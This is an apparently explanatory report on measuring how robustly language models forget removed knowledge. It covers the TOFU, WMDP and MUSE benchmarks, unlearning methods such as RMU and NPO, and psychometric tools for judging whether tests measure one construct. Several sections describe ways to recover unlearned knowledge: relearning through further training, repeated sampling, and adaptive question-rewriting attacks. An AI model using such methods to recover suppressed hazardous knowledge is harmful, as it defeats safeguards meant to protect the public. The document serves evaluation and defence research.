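# Is the robustness of knowledge removal in language models one measurable construct or several?

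## What it means to remove knowledge from a language model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the model's other abilities. Much of the current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous collection of text, and in the process it stores a good deal of what the text contains, including home addresses, pages of novels and laboratory methods. This information is spread across billions of numbers, called the model's weights, and engineers have no reliable way to find a single fact among them and delete it.

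Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026), most early work responded to privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which includes a "right to be forgotten". Authors and newspapers now also want copyrighted text removed from models, and developers want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

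### Forget set, retain set and reference model

Unlearning starts by splitting the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should be kept. The surest way to remove the forget set's influence is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This new model is called the reference model, and an unlearned model should behave like it.

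Retraining a large model is rarely practical. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, attribute this to the scale of the training data and add that outside auditors cannot access companies' proprietary datasets. So researchers usually adjust the finished model with a short round of extra training, hoping to approximate the reference model with a small fraction of the compute.

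The reference model may answer some forget-set questions correctly because, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out, it generalizes from the data it kept. If the forget set contains one newspaper's report of an election, for example, the winner's name probably appears in many other reports. A model can also score above zero without knowing the answer. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, questions about invented novelists and measured how far the wording of its answers overlapped with that of the correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was already 0.36 before any training on these novelists, and 0.98 afterwards. Full-sentence answers share names and phrasing with the question whether or not the fact in them is right, so an unlearned model that scored zero on this measure would probably be damaged.

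### Three things "removed" can mean

Someone who asks for knowledge to be removed may have any of three aims. The first is non-disclosure, which means the model does not give the answer when asked. The second is irrecoverability, which means nobody can recover the answer by any method. The third, and in principle the most demanding, is indistinguishability, which means no test can distinguish the model from the reference model.

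Different people want different kinds of removal. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, imagine an author who asks a developer to remove the Harry Potter books from a model. The author may want the model to stop reproducing passages and answering questions about the plot, which is non-disclosure, and also to show no sign that the books were in its training data, which requires indistinguishability. For hazardous knowledge, the worry is that a determined adversary could recover it, and Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, give irrecoverability as a primary motivation. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing the influence of data from a model's parameters and suppressing the model's outputs, and warns that treating the two as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

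A model can meet one aim and miss the others. Suppose a model learned from a short biography that Oda Brekkhus, an invented novelist, was born in Vardø, Norway. Brekkhus asks the developer to remove this fact, and the developer trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about her. The model now gives that reply when someone asks where she was born, which achieves non-disclosure.

Then someone asks the same question 200 times with the model's usual randomness switched on, and four of the replies mention Vardø. Someone else, with a copy of the weights, briefly trains the model on Brekkhus's publisher and prizes, and it gives her birthplace again although the new training text never mentions it. Both results show that the knowledge was recoverable. The model also fails on indistinguishability, and would even if Vardø never resurfaced. A model trained without the biography would guess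 Oslo or Bergen from the Norwegian name. This one guesses a town for any other made-up Norwegian novelist and declines only for Brekkhus, so an observer can infer that something about her was hidden.

Real unlearning methods leave such traces. Lee and colleagues tested whether an outsider could distinguish forget-set text from text that had never been in training by comparing how well the model predicts each. Unlearning can reveal that text was in the training data by doing too little, so that the model still predicts it suspiciously well, or too much, so that the model predicts it abnormally badly. Most of the eight methods they tested reduced reproduced passages and correct answers to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage of who or what had been in the training data.

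### How the methods work

The eight methods in the table below, most of which Lee and colleagues did not test, are all included in the open software library that Dorna, Mekala and colleagues built to compare them in *OpenUnlearning* (2025). Nearly all are variations on ordinary training, which lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a given text. The crudest form of unlearning instead raises the loss on the forget set. Lee, Kim and Jo note in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) that this makes the whole model collapse if left unchecked. The later methods can be read as ways of keeping the damage local.

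| How it works | Method | What the training does |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the loss | GradDiff | Raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set |
| Preference-style losses | NPO | Makes forget-set answers less likely than they were in the original model, with a push that fades as they become rare |
| | SimNPO | Does the same without the comparison to the original model, and adjusts for the length of the answer |
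| | AltPO | Favors a plausible alternative answer over the true one |
| Training to say "I don't know" | IdkNLL | Trains on "I don't know" as though it were the correct answer |
| | IdkDPO | Favors "I don't know" over the true answer |
| Distillation with edited outputs | UNDIAL | Marks down the true answer in the model's own word predictions, then trains a copy to match the edited predictions |
| Disturbing internal representations | RMU | Pushes the model's internal activity on forget-set text toward a random direction, and holds it steady on other text |

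"Preference-style" refers to a common way of training chatbots, in which the model learns to favor the better of two answers. NPO uses only the worse answer from each pair.

None of these training objectives includes the reference model. The two "I don't know" methods train directly for non-disclosure, and any further effect would be incidental. RMU acts deeper in the model, on the activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer), but the change is narrow. Li and colleagues, who devised it, altered only three layers of each model and conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would classify these methods as suppression, obfuscation, editing or refusal, and reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a retrained model. This report uses the word more broadly because the broader usage is so common.

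### The benchmarks

Three test sets recur throughout this research. The most controlled is TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, which consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each, all written by GPT-4. Researchers first train a model on the full set, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, nothing about them should be in the model's earlier training, so the researchers know exactly where the knowledge came from. They can also train the same starting model on only the remaining authors and use it as a reference. However, the setup is artificial, and a fact learned from a few pages of recent training may be easier to remove than one learned from thousands of documents.

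WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has the opposite strengths. Li and colleagues collected 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by experts at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid spreading dangerous information, they chose questions that border on dangerous knowledge without containing the most sensitive parts. The benchmark uses existing models, which learned from internet text. The unlearning method RMU lowered the accuracy of one of them, Zephyr-7B, on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and lowered its score on a broad test of general knowledge by only one percentage point. But there is no clean split of the original training data and no reference model, so WMDP cannot directly test for indistinguishability.

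MUSE lies between the two. Lee and colleagues used real text (BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books) and trained a reference model for comparison. Three of their six criteria cover what the imagined author above wanted. The other three cover what the company running the model wants, which is for the model to keep its other abilities and for the removal method to handle large removals and successive requests. The privacy score uses the reference model. For reproduced passages and answers to questions, the benchmark simply treats lower scores as better, as Yoon and colleagues observe.

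### What the person seeking the knowledge has

Whether knowledge counts as recoverable depends on the methods available for recovering it. An ordinary user may ask one question and get one reply. Most benchmarks simulate this with greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most likely next word.

A more patient user can ask the same question repeatedly and get different replies, because chatbots normally pick words with some randomness. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MUSE's news articles, a question about the number of the bus route that was to replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. After GradDiff or NPO, the model's greedy reply was irrelevant text, but the most revealing of 64 sampled replies contained the right number, 669. The reference model, trained without the article, also produced 669 in one of its 64 replies. The question contains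 the number 666, so a lucky guess is plausible. Even a model trained without the forget set can therefore fail a test of whether the answer ever appears.

With more effort, the person can use each reply to choose the next question, and software can automate this. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had a second language model rewrite each question over several rounds, trying up to 4,220 versions per question and keeping those whose replies came closest to the hidden answer. The search doesn't require access to the weights, but it requires the hidden answer, both to rewrite the questions and to score the replies. It is therefore more useful to an auditor, who already knows the answer, than to a stranger trying to learn it.

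A copy of the weights gives the most access, and anyone can get one when a developer publishes a model openly. Someone with the weights can train the model further, compress it by storing its weights less precisely, or inspect its internal activity for traces of the answer. Dorna and colleagues include all three in their library as stress tests. Someone with the weights can also run automated searches that calculate which changes to a question would make a given answer more likely.

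### One property or several?

The choice of test matters, because RMU looks robust in one study and weak in another. Li and colleagues ran a search of that last kind against Yi-34B, a larger model, using two questions adapted from WMDP. The original model gave the answers in fewer than 50 steps, while the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. Two years later, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tried adversarial questioning on models that had forgotten two of TOFU's authors. The average success rates of the attack against RMU, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO were between 72.8% and 84.3%, compared with 87.5% against a model with no protection. The studies used different models, facts and attacks, and the earlier one relied on only two questions, so the contrast alone doesn't show which difference was responsible.

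Researchers often speak of the robustness of unlearning as if it were a single quantity. Removal robustness, in this usage, is how well knowledge stays removed when someone tries to recover it. Researchers infer it from test results rather than observing it directly, which makes it what psychologists call a construct, like intelligence or anxiety. At least four kinds of test are in use: plain questions, further training, repeated sampling and adaptive attack. These tests can rank the same removal methods differently, which raises the question of whether they all measure one construct.

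Tests of knowledge removal may all be noisy measurements of a single property, robustness. In that case, their disagreements are mostly measurement error, and a good average would settle which removal method is best. The tests may instead measure several distinct properties, so that a model can be strong in one and weak in another, and an average hides what a developer most needs to know. Or each test may measure robustness only against a particular attacker and relative to a particular standard of comparison, in which case "how robust is the removal?" has no answer until someone specifies both.

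## Four ways to test removal and what each computes

Any score from these tests depends on both the model and the procedure, and working out a few scores by hand gives an idea of how much the procedure contributes. In the earlier example, a benchmark might store the answer as "Oda Brekkhus was born in Vardø, Norway", which has seven words. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but counting each word as one token keeps the arithmetic simple.

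### Forget scores

A forget score is any measure of how badly a model does on plain questions about the forget set. Researchers usually compute how well the model does, then either treat a low number as success or subtract it from 1, as Rybak and colleagues do.

The TOFU figures of 0.36 and 0.98 are ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlapping wording. Maini and colleagues take the model's greedy reply and find the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the stored answer, allowing gaps. They divide the length of that sequence by the length of the stored answer. Suppose the stored answer is "Oda Brekkhus was born in Vardø, Norway" and the unlearned model replies "Oda Brekkhus was born in Bergen, Norway". The reply names the wrong town but scores 0.86, because six of the seven words match. The one-word reply "Vardø" is correct and scores 0.14. This mismatch between score and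 correctness is smaller when the stored answer is only a word or two, as in MUSE's news questions.

The probability score uses the probability that the model gives to each word of the stored answer, given the question and the words before it, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Because long answers are always improbable, Maini and colleagues raise the product to the power of 1 divided by the number of tokens. Suppose the answer has seven words, each a single token, and the model gives Vardø a probability of 0.01 and every other word 0.9. The product is about 0.005, and its seventh root is 0.47. The model has almost stopped naming the town, but the score is still high because the other six words are easy to predict.

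Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, recommend a stricter measure, extraction strength, which comes from earlier research on memorization. The tester gives the model the question and the opening words of the stored answer, and checks whether the model completes the rest word for word. The score is

extraction strength = 1 − (length of the shortest opening that is enough ÷ length of the answer).

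A model that needs no opening words scores 1. The model that guesses Bergen needs the first six words, including Vardø, before it correctly finishes with "Norway", so it scores 1 − 6/7 = 0.14. The same model, with one changed word, therefore scores 0.86 on ROUGE-L, 0.47 on probability and 0.14 on extraction strength. If it gave every word a probability of 0.9 before unlearning, it would have scored 1, 0.9 and 1 on these measures.

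Training can inflate the probability of one particular phrasing, so a model could know the fact and still give the stored sentence a low probability after unlearning. Maini and colleagues designed the truth ratio to catch this. They had GPT-4 paraphrase the true answer and write five false answers in a similar form, such as "Brekkhus's birthplace is Tromsø, Norway". With each probability adjusted for length as before,

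truth ratio = average probability of the false answers ÷ probability of the paraphrased true answer.

If the false answers average 0.3 and the true one gets 0.6, the ratio is 0.5, and the model still scores the true answer higher. A ratio of 1 means the true answer's score equals the false answers' average. If unlearning swaps the two numbers, the ratio becomes 2, and the model now scores the false answers higher on average.

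Other researchers use the same name for different formulas. Dorna and colleagues divide the probability of the true answer by the sum of the true and false probabilities, so a high score means more knowledge. Their version gives 0.67 before the swap and 0.33 after it. They also describe a variant, which they attribute to Maini and colleagues, that takes the smaller of the original ratio and its inverse. This variant gives 0.5 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a model that prefers the truth by two to one from a model that prefers falsehoods by two to one. That would be a defect in a measure of disclosure, but it makes more sense for privacy, where a strong preference in either direction may reveal that someone has tampered with the model.

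All of these scores need only the unlearned model. TOFU's Forget Quality also needs the reference model, and it is the only one of the five that measures indistinguishability directly. The tester computes the truth ratio of every forget-set question on both models and compares the two lists of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the largest gap, D, between the two cumulative distributions. A D of 0.2 means, for example, that 50% of the questions fall below some truth ratio in the unlearned model and only 30% do in the reference model. Forget Quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution. A high value is good because it means the test did not detect a difference between the models.

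Maini and colleagues chose this test because the usual alternatives compare only averages or medians, and two models can have the same average but very different distributions. In their checks, comparing reference models trained on different retain sets gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 on forget-set questions. A Llama-2-7B model that had learned all the authors and unlearned none had a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ against its reference.

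A p-value also depends on the number of questions. With n questions put to both models, the formula that Maini and colleagues give reduces to

p = 2 × exp(−n × D²).

TOFU's forget sets have 40, 200 or 400 questions. For the same gap of 0.2 between the model and the reference, Forget Quality is 0.40 with 40 questions, 0.0007 with 200 and 0.0000002 with 400. With the usual cutoff of 0.05, the model passes only on the smallest forget set. Forget Quality can therefore rank methods tested on the same forget set, but values from forget sets of different sizes are not comparable. Maini and colleagues warn that a model that produces gibberish can also score well, because it may assign equally low probabilities to true and false answers. They always report Forget Quality alongside a measure of the model's remaining abilities.

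WMDP's forget score is accuracy, the share of four-choice questions on which the model assigns the highest probability to the correct letter.

### Relearning

A relearning test trains the unlearned model further and measures its forget score at regular intervals to produce a recovery curve. If the model regains the knowledge much faster than a model without that knowledge could learn it, some of the knowledge was probably still there.

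The curve depends on both the model and the training. The tester may train on the whole forget set, on a small part of it, or on related text that leaves the answers out, as in the example of Brekkhus's publisher and prizes. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with a similar sentence structure to the forget set restored more of the removed knowledge than text on the same topic did. Training with LoRA, which updates only a small fraction of a model's parameters, also restored the knowledge faster than training the full model.

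The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also affects recovery. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran each relearning attack for 500 steps at several learning rates and took the highest recovery at each step count. This simulates an attacker who has found the best learning rate. They ran the same test on a model that had never trained on the forget set, because fast recovery is little evidence of remaining knowledge if the material is easy to learn from scratch.

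Whole curves are hard to rank, so researchers reduce each one to a single number. The simplest is the number of steps the model takes to reach a threshold. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a version called relearn time, which counts passes through the forget set until the model regains its original accuracy. An unlearned model can recover most of its accuracy quickly but take very long to recover the last bit, so some researchers set the threshold slightly below the original accuracy. *Lost but not erased* (2026), which studied speech models that had lost an earlier language, measured accuracy every 100 steps and interpolated linearly between measurements to estimate when the model crossed the threshold.

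The choice of threshold can decide the ranking. Here are two invented models, P and Q, with scores that run from 0 to 1:

| Training steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Model Q | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

P reaches a threshold of 0.5 after 100 steps and Q after 180, so Q looks more robust. With a threshold of 0.8, P looks more robust because it takes about 333 steps, while Q takes 280.

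Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, avoid a threshold by measuring error over the whole run. At each step they subtract a fully trained model's error from the model's error on the forget set, then add up the differences. A larger total means slower relearning. If a fully trained model scores 1, the five measurements above give totals of 2.15 for P and 2.55 for Q, which ranks Q higher again.

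This total reflects the starting point as well as the speed. Tran and Woo prove an upper limit on it for a simplified case, in which the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl) and the training is ordinary gradient descent. The limit is a factor for how difficult the loss surface makes training, multiplied by the gap between the unlearned model's loss and the lowest achievable loss. That gap is essentially a forget score. Language models don't have convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover them, but in any training run a model that starts with worse performance on the removed material has more to recover. Forget scores therefore correlate to some extent with relearning speed and with steps to a threshold because of how these measures are calculated.

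Dorna and colleagues measure gains instead, which removes the starting level, and they bring in the reference model. They train both models on the forget set by the same amount and compute

r = gain of the reference model ÷ gain of the unlearned model,

then replace any value above 1 with 1. Suppose the reference model rises from 0.20 to 0.50 and the unlearned model from 0.10 to 0.70. The gains are 0.30 and 0.60, so r is 0.5, and the unlearned model has relearned twice as much. If it had gained only 0.20, r would be 1.5 and the final score would be 1.

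They built this ratio to measure metric robustness, meaning whether a metric's verdict of successful unlearning remains stable when someone compresses or retrains the model. To measure removal robustness instead, a tester would choose one metric and compare models on it. The cap would then be a limitation, because every model that relearns no faster than the reference gets the same score. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, uses the inverse ratio without a cap, so a high value means fast relearning. After 50 training updates, every unlearned model had recovered more than the reference on celebrity faces but less on images of handwritten digits, so with the cap all the digit models would tie at 1.

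### Sampling leakage

In a sampling test, the weights and the question stay the same, and the model replies many times with its randomness switched on. Reisizadeh and colleagues give each reply a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the answer it reveals, and define

leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ)],

the expected score of the most revealing of k replies. If the scorer gives only 0 or 1, this is the probability that at least one of the k replies leaks the answer. The result for a whole benchmark is the average over its questions.

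The obvious way to estimate leak@k is to draw k replies and record the highest score. This is correct on average but very noisy, because with a yes-or-no scorer each question contributes either 0 or 1. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw a larger number of replies, n, and average over every group of k that they could have picked from them. If c of the n replies leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

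where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of groups with no leak in them.

Suppose the model answers the question about Brekkhus 10 times and mentions Vardø once, and the tester wants to estimate leak@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five replies, and C(9, 5) = 126 of them avoid the leak, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. Using the observed leak rate of 10% to calculate 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 gives estimates that are too low on average, because it treats an uncertain estimate of the leak rate as exact.

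The same idea works for graded scores. If three replies score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and k is 2, the three possible pairs have maximums of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The estimate is the average of these maximums, 0.67. Reisizadeh and colleagues give a formula that computes this average from the sorted scores without listing every group.

They drew 200 replies per question and computed leak@k for values of k up to 128. That is enough for a stable average over many questions, but it gives little information about any one of them. If a question produces no leaks in 200 replies, the estimate is zero for every k. But a question with a true leak rate of 1.5% would also produce no leaks in 200 replies about one time in twenty, and the probability that at least one of 128 further replies would leak the answer is about 85%.

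Two decoding settings control the randomness. Temperature determines how evenly the model spreads its choices, and top-p restricts it to the most likely next words whose probabilities add up to p. At a top-p of 0.2, the model nearly always has only one word to choose from. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage on TOFU hardly rose with k at this setting, even at a high temperature. A leak@k figure is therefore hard to interpret without its decoding settings.

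The scorer also varies by benchmark. For TOFU, it is a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, which gives 1 if the reply implies the true answer and 0 otherwise. For MUSE, it is ROUGE-L. For WMDP, there are two scorers, multiple-choice accuracy and a judge, which is a separate language model that grades the reply. On TOFU, leak@k and a plain ROUGE-L score therefore differ in the scorer as well as the number of replies.

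### Adaptive-attack recovery

An adaptive attack also takes the best of many attempts, but each round of attempts builds on the last. Rybak and colleagues used a search that repeats three steps: propose new versions of a question, score the replies, and select the best versions for rewriting. The search stops when a reply passes the success threshold or the budget runs out.

The budget of 4,220 versions per question is split over five rounds. The first round produces 1,500 versions of the original question. The best 20 of these each get 80 rewrites, the best 12 of the results get 50 each, the best eight get 40 each, and the best five get 40 each. The first two rounds produce 3,100 versions, nearly three quarters of the budget.

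Adaptive-attack recovery is the share of forget-set questions for which the search succeeds at least once. A failure means only that this search, with this budget, didn't recover the answer. In preliminary runs, Rybak and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the search effort between breadth and depth, using the same SimNPO model, the same 200 questions and the same judge. The searches recovered 47.5%, 42% and 51% of the answers, a spread of nine percentage points.

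The definition of success matters at least as much. On TOFU, Rybak and colleagues had a judge model compare each reply with the hidden answer. When a person checked the judge's decisions, replies that scored around 0.8 counted as failures. These replies contained traces of the answer but were somewhat ambiguous. For WMDP's multiple-choice questions, the score during the search was the probability the model gave to the correct letter, so the search needed access to those probabilities, not just the model's text.

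*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* used a similar search and also reported an "attack success rate", but it counted any reply scoring above 0.2 as a success and calculated the rate over replies rather than questions. It tested each method with eight types of attack on 40 questions, for 320 replies. If exactly one of the eight attacks recovered the answer to each question, the success rate would be 100% by question but 12.5% by reply. Its success rates are therefore not directly comparable with the 60% that Rybak and colleagues reached against SimNPO on TOFU.

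Adaptive attacks are also hard to compare with plain sampling because they usually get more attempts. Rybak and colleagues used up to 1,000 random replies per question as a baseline, while the search tried as many as 4,220 versions. Some of the search's advantage could therefore come from the extra attempts. To isolate the effect of learning from earlier replies, a tester would have to give both methods the same number of attempts.

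### One trait, two rankings

In psychological testing, a trait is the property that a measure is supposed to capture. Two tests can rank the same models differently even when they capture the same trait, as an example with 1,000 forgotten items shows.

Suppose Model A leaks each of 1,000 items with probability 0.01 each time it is asked, while Model B always leaks the same 10 items and never the others. If we ask about every item once, both models leak about 10 items and score about 0.01. If we ask about every item 100 times, Model A leaks different items on each pass, and the chance that it leaks a given item at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Model B leaks only the same 10 items, so its score stays at 0.01.

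If Model B leaks 20 items instead of 10, the models no longer tie at k = 1, and their ranking reverses as k grows. Model B leaks more at k = 1, scoring 0.02 against Model A's 0.01. Model A leaks more by k = 3, and at k = 100 it scores 0.63 while Model B still scores 0.02. Both tests measure the chance that a reply reveals an item. The models differ in how that chance is spread over the items, and neither has a separate ability to withstand repeated questions.

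The spread still matters in practice because a developer could find Model B's 20 items and deal with them one by one, which would not work for Model A. But a tester who had the leak probability for every item could calculate both rankings from those probabilities without running a second test.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how the success rate grows with repeated attempts at solving mathematics problems and at getting models to answer harmful requests. If p is the chance of success on one attempt at an item, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches 1 exponentially fast. The average over many items can approach 1 much more slowly, as a power of k, if enough of them have a tiny p. Two sets of items with the same average p can therefore produce very different curves. Reisizadeh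 and colleagues fit a power-law curve to their leakage results and report both the starting level of leakage and how fast it grows.

In their results on TOFU at the most random decoding settings, the ranking of two unlearning methods, LoUK and BLUR-NPO, reversed as the number of replies grew. LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO on a single reply (0.049 against 0.109) but more at 128 replies (0.602 against 0.552). In almost all their other comparisons, rankings stayed the same as k changed. An uneven spread of leaks over the questions could explain the exception, but averages over questions are not enough to confirm it.

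### What each test varies

Most pairs of tests differ in several ways. An adaptive attack differs from a ROUGE-L forget score in the wording of the question, the number of attempts and the scorer, and any of these could cause the two to disagree. To find the cause, a tester has to change one row of this table at a time.

| | Forget scores | Relearning | Sampling leakage | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
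| **Question wording** | Original or a fixed paraphrase | Usually the same as for the forget score | Original | Rewritten in every round |
| **Decoding** | One greedy reply, or none if the score uses probabilities | Same as for the forget score | k random replies | Replies to many versions of the question |
| **Weights** | Unchanged | Changed by further training | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| **Search effort** | None | Training steps, data and learning rate | Number of replies, k | Number of rounds and versions, guided by earlier scores |
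| **Answer format** | Sentence, short answer or letter | Same as for the forget score | Sentence, short answer or letter | Sentence or letter |
| **Scorer** | Word overlap, probability, accuracy or a comparison with the reference model | Any forget score, measured repeatedly | Word overlap, accuracy, an implication check or a judge model | Judge model, or probability of the correct letter |

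## How to tell one trait from several: the multitrait-multimethod matrix and factor analysis

Psychologists have been interpreting tests that disagree for more than a century, and two papers from the 1950s explain much of what someone testing knowledge removal needs to know. Both papers rely on correlations. For removal tests, a researcher would score a set of unlearned models on two tests and compute the correlation between the scores across the models. The correlation is 1 if the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling straight line.

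### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". For removal robustness, unlearned models take the place of people. Construct validity, the extent to which test scores reflect the construct, becomes a concern when no single criterion fully captures what researchers want to measure. Irrecoverability lacks such a criterion because nobody can try every possible way of recovering the knowledge, whereas a tester can, at least in principle, check indistinguishability by training the reference model and comparing the unlearned model with it.

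Without a criterion to check a test against, researchers have to support the test with a network of predictions. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a questionnaire that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The questionnaire might measure either academic ambition or proneness to anxiety. Further studies find that it correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Researchers would expect this whole pattern from a measure of anxiety but not from a measure of ambition.

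They also explain why validity is a matter of degree. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the researcher considers irrelevant to creativity. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation they have in common, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, the relevant share is between about 36% and 84%.

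When a predicted correlation fails to appear, the result alone doesn't show whether one of the tests or the idea of the construct is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl describe a researcher who builds an intelligence test from seven tasks and finds that only four correlate with one another, including vocabulary and general knowledge. The researcher decides that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block puzzle with instructions in mime correlates with the same four tasks, so the definition has to change again. Removal robustness is at a similarly early stage, with a name and several tests but no agreed theory of which scores should rise together.

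### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every test combines a trait with a method. A written physics exam measures reading ability as well as knowledge of physics. If its scores correlate with those on a written history exam, the reason could be that good students know both subjects or that fast readers do better on both exams. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of correlations among all the scores.

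Here is an invented matrix for removal tests. One trait is silence on plain questions, meaning how rarely the model gives an answer it was supposed to forget. The other is resistance to retraining, meaning how little of the knowledge returns after a fixed amount of further training. The two methods, multiple-choice questions and free-text answers, each measure both traits, and a higher score always means more successful removal.

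| | Silence, multiple choice | Silence, free text | Resistance, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silence, free text** | 0.6 | | |
| **Resistance, multiple choice** | 0.7 | 0.5 | |
| **Resistance, free text** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Campbell and Fiske give four conditions for reading such a matrix:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. Here they correlate at 0.6, so the matrix passes.
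2. These correlations should be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method. The matrix passes again, with 0.6 against 0.5.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The matrix fails, with 0.6 against 0.7.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use. With only two traits there is no pattern to compare, so this condition needs at least three.

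Meeting the first condition is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the others is evidence of discriminant validity. The matrix fails the condition on method because a model's multiple-choice score for silence correlates more strongly with its multiple-choice score for resistance than with its free-text score for silence. A lab that used multiple choice for both traits would find a correlation of 0.7 between them and might conclude that plain questions are a good guide to resistance, but it would find 0.5 if it tested silence with multiple choice and resistance with free text.

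The answer format could plausibly have this effect. A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" to questions about Oda Brekkhus seems to know nothing about her when it answers in free text. But if a multiple-choice question lists Vardø among four towns, the same model may still give the highest probability to the correct letter, both before and after retraining.

The invented numbers resemble a real matrix that Campbell and Fiske reprint, in which testers measured knowledge of mechanical and of electrical facts with both verbal and pictorial questions. Tests of the same knowledge in different formats correlated at 0.61 and 0.51, tests of different knowledge in the same format at 0.63 and 0.64, and tests that differed in both at 0.49 and 0.45. Many matrices are worse. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association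 test meant to measure the same traits. The two methods correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 on each trait, while the classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78.

When two methods of measuring a trait give results that don't agree, Campbell and Fiske suggest three possible explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing because the responses are specific to each test. For knowledge removal, the last explanation would mean that a model's robustness is specific to each attack.

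Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on what the researcher wants to know. The invented matrix treats resistance to retraining as a trait. But someone who wants to know how much knowledge is left in the model could treat retraining and plain questions as two methods of measuring that one trait. The correlations between them, which looked like a failure to separate two traits, would then count as evidence that the methods converge. This researcher would need a different second trait for comparison, such as general ability. Campbell and Fiske rearranged data from a test of social intelligence in this way. The data did not support social intelligence as a separate trait, but they gave some support to comprehension and vocabulary as traits when social content was treated as a method.

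Agreement between two clearly different methods of measuring a trait is enough to show convergence, but researchers can never finish showing that the trait is distinct, because they can only compare it with the other traits they have measured.

### How unreliable scores lower correlations

Two tests of the same trait can correlate weakly simply because both are noisy. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, an early attempt to bring measurement theory to the scoring of machine-written text, start from the classical assumption that an observed score is a true score plus random error. A test's reliability is the share of variation in its observed scores that comes from the true scores. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, then

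observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Suppose the true correlation between silence and resistance is 1, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The observed correlation would then be √0.30, or about 0.55. A researcher who ignored reliability might take this as evidence of two traits. If both tests had a reliability of 0.9, the same observed correlation would imply a true correlation of about 0.61, and the case for two traits would be much stronger.

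To estimate reliability, a tester must decide what to repeat. Xiao and colleagues distinguish stability (whether a metric gives the same score to the same output twice) from consistency (whether scores stay similar across different test items). A ROUGE-L score is perfectly stable because it is a fixed calculation, but it could still change considerably if the tester replaced the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set with 40 others. For relearning, the tester would also need to repeat the retraining with the data in a different order.

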